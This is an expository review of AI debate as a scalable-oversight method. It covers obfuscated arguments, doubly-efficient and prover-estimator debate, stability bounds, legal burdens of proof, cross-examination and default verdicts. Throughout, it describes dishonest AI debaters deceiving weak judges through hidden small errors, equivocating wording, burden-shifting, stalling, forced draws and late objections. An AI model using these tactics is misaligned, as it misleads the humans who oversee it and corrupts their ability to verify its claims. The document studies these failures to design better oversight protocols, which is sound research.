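Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would survive a few mistakes. They had hoped that debate could establish conclusions whose full justification was far too long to write out, but now thought it could establish only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, a version of NP in which the judge may check the witness using randomness.

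They also thought that many important decisions have no such justification. They suggested that to supervise an AI system that makes these decisions, developers would have to either find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or have some other reason to trust what the system has learned from its training data.

### Small errors spread over many intervals

When Alice claimed there were 9 primes up to 20, Bob always knew which half of her count was wrong. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over short intervals and have to estimate the rest.

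Suppose the two debaters are counting the numbers with some property in a range of about a million, which they can divide into 1,024 intervals short enough to count directly. Both know that the true total is 50,000, but the dishonest debater says 50,008. It estimates the count for each half of the range, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to its false total. On average, each half's estimate is now too high by 4. The honest debater's own estimates aren't accurate enough to show which half to challenge.

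The average excess falls to 2 at the next split, then to 1, and after ten splits it is 8/1,024, or less than a hundredth. If the estimates are accurate enough, the dishonest debater's counts for most of the short intervals will probably be exactly right. If about eight of these counts are wrong, an honest debater who guesses at every split has a chance of roughly 8/1,024, or 1 in 128, of reaching a wrong count.

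A larger lie is easier to catch. If the dishonest debater had said 50,512, about half of the short intervals could be wrong. But a total often matters because it is close to a threshold, where a small error is enough to change the answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to write out its full argument. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater can win with little more work than solving the problem alone would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs to do much less work than the honest debater. In the simplest version, the debaters agree on a procedure for answering the question, some steps of which may call for human judgement. Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks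 only that one.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find a wrong step by carrying out the procedure himself. If the procedure has 1,024 steps, Bob may have to check them all, but the judge checks only one. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is.

This deals with both earlier examples. The honest debater can write out a primality test or the argument about the 90 numbers. The dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor or every string of 180 bits, which is impossible.

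People often disagree about matters of judgement, so another version of the protocol treats each human answer as random. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people whether they see such a flaw. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

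In a procedure with T steps, errors of about 1/T in each probability are too small to notice but may together change the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore assume that the procedure is "K-Lipschitz", which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

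The number of human answers needed can be very large even if it doesn't grow. With the protocol's figures, one disputed step takes roughly 20 million answers, even when K is 1. Such figures are usually chosen to keep a proof simple, and a practical version could presumably work with far fewer answers.

Doubly-efficient debate excludes claims whose full justification is too long to write out or contains steps that a person couldn't check. An expert's instinct doesn't count unless the expert can turn it into steps that a person can check. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements and that those judgements are right. In slides about the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments and human bias as future work. They also treat "harder to lie, than to refute a lie" as a requirement that the rules of a debate should meet, whereas the 2018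 proposal assumed it.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow only one branch of an argument. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob's probability favours her answer.
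2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original question.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
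5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim as the question.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice again gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that her answer is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 from Bob nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 to him the other time, so on average she gains nothing. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess the false subclaim and would lose nine times out of ten.

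But Bob can use the same trick against a true answer. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still say that one is false but he doesn't know which. Whichever one Alice picks, he is wrong by only 0.1. With a hundred subclaims the error would be only 0.01, even though he has denied a conclusion that is certainly true.

### The stability assumption

To prevent this, the protocol relies on a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors depend on one another.

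If a conclusion needs all of its hundred subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each can make it certain that one is false, so ρ is 100. If it needs only a majority to be true, and two thirds are, ρ is about 4. To deny the conclusion in this second case, Bob would have to give some true subclaim at least a 25% chance of being false, and Alice could pick that one.

The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ each round. If Bob is wrong by ε about a conclusion, he must be wrong by at least ε/ρ about some subclaim. His error can therefore shrink each round, but the rising stakes keep his penalty from shrinking with it.

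Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- If Alice is honest, can answer all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

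Alice therefore does best by being right as often as she can. This result is about her average over many questions, not the verdict on any one of them. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob adapts to it, so the paper recommends training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. The limit on his computing power also grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in a round. It includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

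Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the original theorem, and are authors on the July 2026 version. The corrected definition of stability uses the probability of each subclaim by itself instead of its probability given the others.

Prover-estimator debate excludes true claims that have only fragile arguments. A mathematical proof is the clearest example of a fragile argument, since every step has to be right. Alice will lose on average if she offers a proof, even if both debaters know the theorem is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. They suggest that debaters might instead prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for less precise subclaims.

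Buhl and colleagues say that instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because the protocol then returns no answer instead of a false one. They add that it won't be very useful if many of the relevant questions are unstable. Nobody has shown how many are, and the diagram of their safety case leaves the evidence for stability blank.

### How far better rules can go

In October 2026 Li, Xun and colleagues replaced this protocol with the simpler one from the example about published papers. Bob picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and Alice loses if her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims.

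If Alice's answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. This bound holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, so it still excludes fragile ones.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Bob and the judge together have to check a number of basic claims proportional to ρᵈ. In the argument with 1,024 steps, each split produces two parts that both have to be true, so ρ is 2, and over ten rounds ρᵈ is 1,024. To be right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, Bob and the judge have to check at least 819 of the steps, so the poor odds of random halving are not due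 to a bad strategy.

The proof leaves two possible approaches. Bob might use his own understanding of the subject to find flaws, or a protocol might use some knowledge of how people make judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues think it implausible that anybody could describe human judgement precisely enough to use the standard methods of the second kind.

Other researchers have asked whether stable arguments need an opponent. Chen and colleagues consider computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change. A single AI system can then prove its result to a judge who checks a random sample of those answers. The sample size is inversely proportional to the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result, and it does not grow with the length of the computation. If that fraction is 5%, the sample size is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20. *Efficient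 Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also studies proofs by a single system and makes a similar assumption.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more stable by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless answer, but it doesn't help if one step in a long proof is false, because the majority will correctly say so and the proof will still fail.

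They also cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no proof by a single system can work for every computation that relies on a sealed device. If the result of a computation depends on every answer from the device being right, the judge has to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such cases because an opponent does the checking and shows the judge the wrong step. An opponent is therefore most useful for fragile arguments short enough for it to check in full.

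## How the wording of a claim decides who must prove what

Suppose Alice says, "This code is safe on every input", and Bob says, "This code has a bug", meaning that it is unsafe on at least one input. Each sentence negates the other, so they are arguing about the same question. In the quantifier game, Bob would be the opponent if they debated Alice's sentence and the defender if they debated his own. Either way, Bob has to name an input and Alice doesn't.

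If Bob said "this code is not safe" and Alice said "this code has no bugs", Bob would still have to name an input, regardless of who spoke first or whose sentence contains a "not". Lawyers call a duty like Bob's a burden of production, and they distinguish it from the burden of convincing the court.

### Burdens of proof in court

Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, describe the two burdens as follows:

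- **Burden of production:** the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. If a party with this burden offers too little, the judge decides the issue against it without asking the jury.
- **Burden of persuasion:** the duty to convince the court by the end, to a set standard. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with this burden loses.

A party can meet the burden of production with fairly weak evidence, as long as reasonable people could disagree about the issue. The burden of persuasion is heavier. The court must find the claim more probable than not in civil cases, and proven beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases.

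In a murder trial, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the court can fall on different sides. The prosecution has to produce evidence that the defendant killed someone and meant to. It doesn't have to anticipate every excuse, so a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it. Once he has, the prosecution must persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. In a contract case, a defendant who says she was insane when she accepted an offer has both burdens, and she loses if the evidence of her insanity is balanced.

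In the dispute about the code, Bob can meet his burden of production by naming an input such as the list 3, 1, 1. He may still have to persuade the judge that the program's output for that list is wrong.

Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical burden". In slides for a later talk, *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018), they define it as falling on whoever would probably lose if the present stage were the last. Williams (2003), in *Burdens and Standards in Civil Litigation*, argues that this is the only burden that moves back and forth during a trial. In the vacation debate, it fell on Alice after Bob said "Bali" and moved to Bob after she mentioned the passport.

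*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore that is closer to a debate before a judge. One person wants an investor to put money into his property, and a second person opposes it. The investor will invest only if somebody convinces her that the property is profitable, so the second person can win without saying anything. But silence is risky because the investor may need very little convincing.

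A law guide from Oxford University Press states the general principle for civil cases as "he who asserts must prove". This doesn't settle the dispute about the code, because Alice and Bob both assert something. The wording of a rule doesn't settle who has the burden of proof either. Williams quotes the legal philosopher Julius Stone, who pointed out that "All animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "All animals which are not gorillas have four legs". Gorillas are an exception in the first sentence and part of the rule's definition in the second, so a court that went by the wording could put the burden on either side.

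In Australian courts, a person who sues over an unpaid loan must prove that the money was a loan and not a gift, but the borrower must prove that he has repaid it. Williams says that logic alone can't explain such decisions, which also depend on practical considerations such as which choice will produce the most correct verdicts. When a lorry's brakes failed and it killed a pedestrian, the House of Lords required the owners to prove that they had taken all reasonable care. Williams approves, because brake failures usually result from poor maintenance.

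The designer of a debate can similarly choose who should lose if the judge remains unsure. The quantifier determines only which debater could settle the claim by producing an instance. If most new programs have bugs, the designer could reasonably require Alice to persuade the judge that this one has none, even though only Bob could settle the matter by pointing to a bug.

### "You can't prove a negative"

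Alice might complain that Bob is asking her to prove a negative, which people often say is impossible. The journalist Tom Standage defends this view in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011). He compares the common demand that a new technology be "proven to do no harm" to a demand for proof that there are no black swans. Researchers can look for harm in every way they can think of, but finding none doesn't show that there is none.

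*You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), by the philosopher Steven Hales, rejects the maxim that you can't. Any claim P is equivalent to "it is not the case that not-P", so anybody who can prove anything can prove a negative. Hales also gives a valid argument that unicorns never existed: if they had, there would be fossils of them, and there are none. Someone could dispute the premises, as with any argument. A believer in Bigfoot can always say that it is hiding in the next stand of trees, but Hales replies that evidence from observation never gives certainty about positive claims either. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia.

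Hales is right about logic, and Standage is right about the limits of searching. But the difficulty Standage describes doesn't come from the word "no":

- "There is no rhinoceros in this room" is negative, and a search can settle it. Smith (2009) recalls that Bertrand Russell once looked under all the desks and found none, though the young Ludwig Wittgenstein remained unconvinced.
- "Not every swan is white" is negative, and one black swan proves it.
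- "Every swan is white" contains no negative, but no number of white swans proves it.
- "There is no life in the universe except on Earth" is negative and very hard to prove. The University of Texas' *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?* explains that one would have to examine the entire universe or reason from an extremely exact model of it.

An unlimited universal claim is hard to prove by observation, whether or not it contains a negative. Alice's claim may be easier to prove, because she may be able to test every input or show from the code that it is safe.

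Courts sometimes require people to prove negatives. In *Abrath v North Eastern Railway Company* (1883), Lord Brett said in the English Court of Appeal that a party who asserts a negative has to prove it. In *Young v. Woodman* (1913), the Supreme Court of New Mexico mentioned a more lenient rule, under which it is sometimes enough to show that the negative is probable. A judge in a debate could similarly ask Alice for whatever proof or search her claim allows, whereas accepting the maxim would excuse her from giving any reasons.

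### Demanding an instance

A judge could require anyone who makes an existential claim to name an instance or lose. This defeats bluffers because if the code is safe and Bob dishonestly claims that some input breaks it, the code will work on any input he names, and the judge can check this.

But the rule also defeats some honest debaters. Suppose the code is meant to compress files, and Alice says that it makes every 1,000-bit file at least one bit shorter and can always restore the original. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such files, but only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 shorter strings of bits, even counting the empty one. At least two files must therefore shrink to the same string, and the code can restore at most one of them correctly. Bob has proved that the code has a bug, but his proof guarantees only one failure. If there is only one, he could test files for the rest of his life without finding it.

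The debate about RSA-2048 raises the same problem, because the honest debater can prove that the number has factors but can't name one.

The judge could relax the rule and accept a proof that an instance exists. This would work for Bob's proof about the compressed files, which is short enough to check. But it would also let a dishonest debater offer a long, obfuscated argument that there must be a bug somewhere.

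A reasonable compromise is to require either an instance or a proof short enough for the opponent to check in full. This would let Bob win the debate about compression and stop most bluffers. An honest programmer would still lose if her only reason for suspecting a bug was long experience with similar code.

### Rewording a claim to shift the burden

A debater who can't meet a burden of proof may try to pass it to the other side. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes a customer who claimed compensation for a dress she said she had left at a dry cleaner's. She had lost the receipt and the cleaner had no record of the dress, so the judge ruled against her. Walton says it would have been a fallacy for her to argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner couldn't prove otherwise. Bob would make the same mistake if he said, "Alice hasn't shown that the code is safe, so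 it has a bug."

Arguments from a lack of evidence are sometimes reasonable. Walton thinks it reasonable to conclude, at least tentatively, that a man isn't a spy if a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that he is. Similarly, if Bob is good at finding bugs and has searched hard without finding any, that is some evidence for Alice's claim.

Walton also shows how a question can contain a claim that needs proof. A member of parliament asks why his constituents are the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks", and the government replies that it is doing its best to retrain people. The government doesn't challenge this description of the cutbacks, although the questioner had the burden of justifying it. If Bob asks why the programmers ignored the bug in the login page, Alice should first ask him to show that there is one.

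A landlord can make the same accusation negatively, by saying that a tenant "did not repair the house", or positively, by saying that he "let the house become dilapidated". Bob could likewise replace "there is an unsafe input" with "this code isn't ready for general use", which doesn't suggest that he has to name an input. If Alice tries to prove that the code is ready, she takes on his burden of proof. She should instead ask him which input he has in mind.

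Some debaters avoid committing to any claim. In one of the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of an iceberg varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and then asked a different question to take control of the conversation.

### One phrase with two meanings

A dishonest debater can also argue for a false claim Y by saying that an ambiguous claim X is true and implies Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other it implies Y but is false. When the opponent challenges either X or the implication, the debater can choose the reading that makes the challenged part true.

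This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it makes practically no difference to the water level. The argument sounds convincing because "the iceberg" can mean two things:

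| Meaning of "the iceberg" | X: its displacement increases | X implies that the water spills over |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True, because more of the ice is now under water | False, because water has taken the place of the air |
| The ice and the air | False, because the total stays the same | True |

If the honest debater attacks X, the dishonest one says it meant the ice alone, but if the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y, the dishonest one says it meant the ice and the air. The honest debater can try to explain this switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in so few words. The judge can't just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

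### Questioning separate copies

Cross-examination, the remedy Barnes and colleagues proposed, works because a saved copy of the dishonest debater has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters long. The honest debater can ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

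In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. What it does next depends on the answers:

- If the copies usually say the ice alone, it attacks the step from X to Y, because the water spills over only if the total displacement increases.
- If they usually say the ice and the air, it attacks X, because the air escapes and doesn't sink with the ice.
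- If they contradict each other, it can show the judge the contradiction.
- If they refuse to answer, it rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

The same method works in the debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the range, and the second count is wrong. Once a copy of Alice has said whether the range includes 5, Bob knows whether to attack the second count or the way she combined the two ranges.

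In the halving debate about a computer, Alice had to state what was in its memory halfway through a run. If the memory is too large to describe within the debate, she can give only a vague description that fits many states. Some of these could follow from the first half of the run and others could lead into the second half, even though none does both. Bob can ask early copies of Alice about individual bits. If their answers are based on one definite state, he can work out which half contains the false step. If they aren't, he can get the copies to contradict each other. This assumes that Bob can predict Alice's answers because he is a copy of the same model.

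Barnes and colleagues also saw problems with their remedy. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but its opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to coordinate. They think the game has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

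The version for human teams had a simpler flaw. A debater who suspected the opponent of changing what they meant could issue a challenge. The opponent's partner, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would answer the same question as the opponent, and the challenger's partner would guess who had given which answer. A correct guess won the debate. A reader pointed out in a comment that any team with less than a 50% chance of winning should therefore issue a challenge and guess.

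### How protocols divide the burdens

Walton distinguishes two kinds of dispute. In the first, the two sides defend opposite claims. In the second, one side tries to prove a claim and the other only has to cast doubt on the proof.

Debates between two rival answers are usually closer to the first kind. But if one debater says there are 9 primes up to 20 and the other says there are 10, both are wrong, so refuting one answer doesn't establish the other. Each debater therefore has their own answer to defend. Committing to an answer also gives the opponent a specific claim to attack, as in the MNIST game.

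Proposer-critic debate is closer to the second kind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer, so it never has to attack an answer it thinks is right, and both sides can win or lose. A critic that objects to a program can give a failing input as evidence, but the format doesn't require one, so the judge has to decide whether to insist on one. If the judge doesn't insist, training may teach critics to win with objections they can't support.

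Speaking order also affects who can answer whom. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, discusses critics that had learned to save their best objection for the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. In American policy debate, a competitive format for students, the side that has to prove its case also speaks last, and nobody may introduce new arguments in the final four speeches.

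Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, replied that human debate is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong, because its most competitive formats have turned into games with hardly any rules. He suggested three remedies for late objections:

- Require debaters to raise an objection at the first opportunity.
- Have both debaters speak at the same time.
- Let a debater give up a little of its reward in return for another round. Barnes and Christiano had already proposed this in 2020.

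The rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, and published in 2020, give both debaters the same duties:

1. Both debaters make an argument of two to four claims at the same time.
2. Each may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. Each either concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

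The researchers wanted this symmetry because dishonest debaters often framed a problem misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack those claims did worse than one who could also present their own case. To test their rules under bad conditions, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

Under these rules, Alice has to argue that the code is safe and can't just wait for Bob to name an input. Bob has to argue that there is a bug. This makes it harder to win by shifting the burden, but each debater has at most 250 characters for the main claim and its support combined.

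Barnes and Christiano later had debaters argue about which answer was better rather than whether a claim was true. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald", since France has no king.

### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a simple mathematical model in which debaters can reveal facts but can't make claims about them. The world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the answer to a question is a number that depends on some of these features. Each debater gives an answer, and they then alternate for N turns each, truthfully revealing one feature per turn. The judge updates his beliefs after each turn, and the debater whose answer is closer to his final estimate wins.

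If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's estimate can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

**One side needs a longer argument.** Suppose the answer is 1 if features 1 to K are all 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, the features could record whether a program works on each of ten inputs. Suppose it works on all ten, the judge initially thinks each result is equally likely to be good or bad, and each debater has five turns. Alice reveals five good results, while Bob reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the program only a 1 in 32 chance of working on all of the other five inputs, so Bob wins with a false answer.

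Bob wins without naming a failing input because the model has no burden of production. If he had to name one, the judge could check it and Bob would lose immediately. The judge also ignores that Bob chose what to reveal. A more suspicious judge would wonder why Bob, who knows every result, never showed a bad one. Kovařík and Carey suggest that letting debaters make broader claims and holding them to those claims would be an important improvement.

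Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of the K features are 1, and 0 otherwise. An example is a lamp that starts off and changes state whenever somebody flips one of six switches. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to have been flipped or not, his estimate of the probability that the lamp is on stays at 50% until he has heard about all six.

The debate is even less stable if he thinks that each switch has only a 1% chance of having been flipped, when in fact somebody has flipped all six. The lamp started off, so it is off again now:

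| Flipped switches revealed | Judge's estimate that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 2% |

If each debater has two turns, the last speaker can reveal another flipped switch or an irrelevant fact, depending on which estimate it prefers.

One side can stall by raising a problem that the other must spend a turn answering. Kovařík and Carey multiply the original answer by a function S(x, y), where x and y are two further features. S is 0 if x is 1 and y is not, and otherwise it is 1. Here x represents an unlikely problem and y an equally unlikely solution. Bob might reveal that the code uses a library with a known security flaw (x = 1), and Alice would have to spend a turn revealing that this copy of the library has been repaired (y = 1). S would then be 1 and the answer unchanged, but Alice would have one turn fewer for her own case.

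Bob can repeat this with other problems. Alice is worse off if a problem takes several facts to resolve. If S stays at 0 until she has revealed five facts, she must reveal five for each turn Bob takes.

These difficulties don't arise when every fact is independent evidence, as with the five clues about the forged painting. Each debater then presents its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking doesn't matter.

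Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest checking whether the result changes when the debaters swap places. Suppose the judge's final estimate is 30% when one side speaks last and 70% when the other does. In their model, any answer between these is equally good for a debater, so even perfect debaters may give one that is at least 20 percentage points from the truth. The check would detect the problem with the lamp but miss the one with the ten-input program, because Bob wins that debate whoever speaks last.

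## Rules for judging when neither side has been refuted

Alice claims that a program is safe on every input, and Bob disputes it. Their debate may end before Bob names an input that breaks the program or Alice proves that there is none. The judge still has to name a winner, and his choice in such cases is his default verdict. Debaters who train on his decisions will learn to aim for that verdict, so it affects later debates too. If it favours a liar, he can win just by keeping the question open until time runs out.

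Researchers have proposed default rules that range from accepting every unrefuted claim to giving no verdict. The researchers disagree mainly about how much the judge can conclude when a debater has a chance to refute a claim and doesn't.

### What silence is worth

In the game with the hidden photograph of a cat or a dog, each debater can reveal only one pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues explain that this limit hardly matters, because Alice can also tell the judge what colour a pixel is without revealing it. If she lies, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so by not revealing it he effectively admits that she is right. Alice can describe dozens of pixels this way, and the judge can believe her about all of them without seeing any.

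This works because Bob can see the whole picture and can easily disprove any lie about a pixel. If he could see only half the picture, his failure to challenge a claim about the other half would not be evidence for it.

Probability theory gives the general rule. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a claim is true with probability p. The opponent never refutes a true claim, and refutes a false one with probability d. A true claim then always survives, and a false one survives with probability 1 − d. The probability that a surviving claim is true is therefore

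p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Take 1,000 claims, half of them true. If d is 0.9, all 500 true claims survive along with 50 false ones, so a surviving claim is true with probability 500/550, or 91%. If d is 0.1, 450 false claims survive, and the probability is only 53%. The starting probability matters too:

| d | Survivor is true, starting from 50% | Survivor is true, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
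| 0.99 | 99% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 11% |

Judges also accept bad objections. If f is the probability that the opponent persuades the judge to reject a true claim, the formula becomes

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.5, d = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a surviving claim has an 89% chance of being true, so an occasional false refutation does little harm. If d is 0.1 instead, the chance is 47%, and survival counts slightly against the claim. Survival counts against a claim whenever f is larger than d. When the two are equal, the judge learns nothing from either silence or an objection. Kenton and colleagues came close to this case in their runs without a word limit, where the critic nearly always won. Both f and d must have been near 1, so losing to the critic was weak evidence that a solution was wrong.

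The value of d depends on the opponent's skill, but also on the form of the claim. Starting from 50%, one attempt at refutation gives:

| Claim | What the opponent has to do | d | Survivor is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The program fails on the list 5, 2, 2" | Run it once | About 1 | About 100% |
| "The program is right on every input" | Find a failing input | 0.65 | 74% |
| "Two thirds of the papers support this", when at most half do | Pick a paper that doesn't | 0.25 | 57% |
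| "50 of the 99 papers support this", when 49 do | Pick the one wrongly counted paper | 0.02 | 51% |
| A 1,024-step argument with one flaw that nobody can locate | Guess the right half ten times | 1/1,024 | 50.02% |
| "The program fails on some input", with no input named | Prove the program correct | Near 0 for most programs | About 50% |

The 0.65 is DeepSeek V3.2's success rate against programs with well-hidden bugs, and the two examples about papers come from Li, Xun and colleagues. Repeated attempts help when d isn't tiny. If the claim about two thirds of the papers is false, an opponent has a 94% chance of catching it within ten random picks. If all ten picks fail to refute the claim, it is 95% likely to be true.

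A judge should also remember that a liar can choose which false claim to make. Even if an opponent catches 90% of false claims on average, a clever liar will look for one of the other 10%, perhaps by leaving the failing input unnamed. The judge should therefore use the d for the lies that a liar would prefer to tell.

### Accepting whatever stands

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, if the debaters stop early because neither wants to contest an objection, the judge should assume that he would probably have accepted the conceded objections if they had been debated. He should also assume that there are no other obvious objections he would have accepted.

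The judge is supposed to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. If he finds convincing evidence that a debater has lied or misled him, that debater loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, he can treat it as true. He doesn't have to weigh one whole argument against the other, which Barnes and colleagues think can be much harder than spotting a lie.

A judge who assumes that one debater is honest may be wrong, because both may be lying. Barnes and colleagues reply that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, however the judge decides between two liars. But training starts a long way from the best strategy. When two mostly dishonest debaters meet, the judge's rule may not reward the one that lies less, so neither has a clear incentive to become more honest.

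Barnes and colleagues were also "pretty sure" that their instruction about concessions was wrong. If the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when it lets a false objection stand, but only an 85% chance of winning a round about that objection, it will concede the objection even though it is false. The dishonest debater, with a 10% chance of winning, has reason to raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time. What the judge can infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect him to infer.

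In the dispute about the program, nobody has refuted either "it is safe on every input" or "it has a bug", so a judge who accepts every unrefuted claim would have to accept both. The judge also needs to know which debater has the burden of persuasion.

A losing debater can also exploit the default. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might force a draw by delaying, causing confusion, or offering an argument too long for either side to follow. If the judge settles draws by tossing a coin, a debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise it to 50% by forcing a draw.

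### Dropped arguments and presumption

In student debate competitions, an argument that the other team never answers is called "dropped" or conceded. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or "Concession")*, judges in Public Forum debate generally count silence as agreement, though the team that made the argument must still explain why it matters. Judges in World Schools and British Parliamentary debate don't always do so.

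If silence counts as agreement, a team gains an advantage by making more arguments than the other team can answer. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, many speakers in American policy debate fit in as many arguments as possible by reading at about 300 words a minute. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* argues that judges encourage sloppy reasoning when they check only which sentences got a reply. One of its examples is the remark "I'm not sure what this argument means but it's dropped." A judge could avoid this by accepting a dropped (unanswered) argument only if it makes a reasonable case by itself.

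Silence has a different meaning under the 2018 rules for AI debate. Bob can win by exposing one flaw, so he has no reason to answer all five of Alice's points. If he attacks one, his silence about the other four shows only that he didn't think they were weaker, and Alice may have lied in all five.

Policy debate also has a tie-breaking rule called presumption. One team, the affirmative, proposes a plan, and the other team, the negative, opposes it. According to *Policy debate*, the negative wins unless the affirmative proves its plan is better than the status quo. The designer of an AI debate could likewise treat every program as unsafe until somebody shows it is safe. This is sensible if running a dangerous program would be much worse than holding back a harmless one. But the side with presumption wins every stalemate, so training will teach it to produce them. Many factual questions, such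 as how many primes there are up to 20, also have no status quo to use as a default.

### Judging on the evidence alone

A judge could instead ignore who conceded what and choose the answer that seems more likely after hearing both sides. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in 2020 that this would train debaters badly. Early in training, when both debaters argue poorly, catching one in a lie is little evidence that the other is right, so a judge who gives his honest opinion will often let the lie go unpunished.

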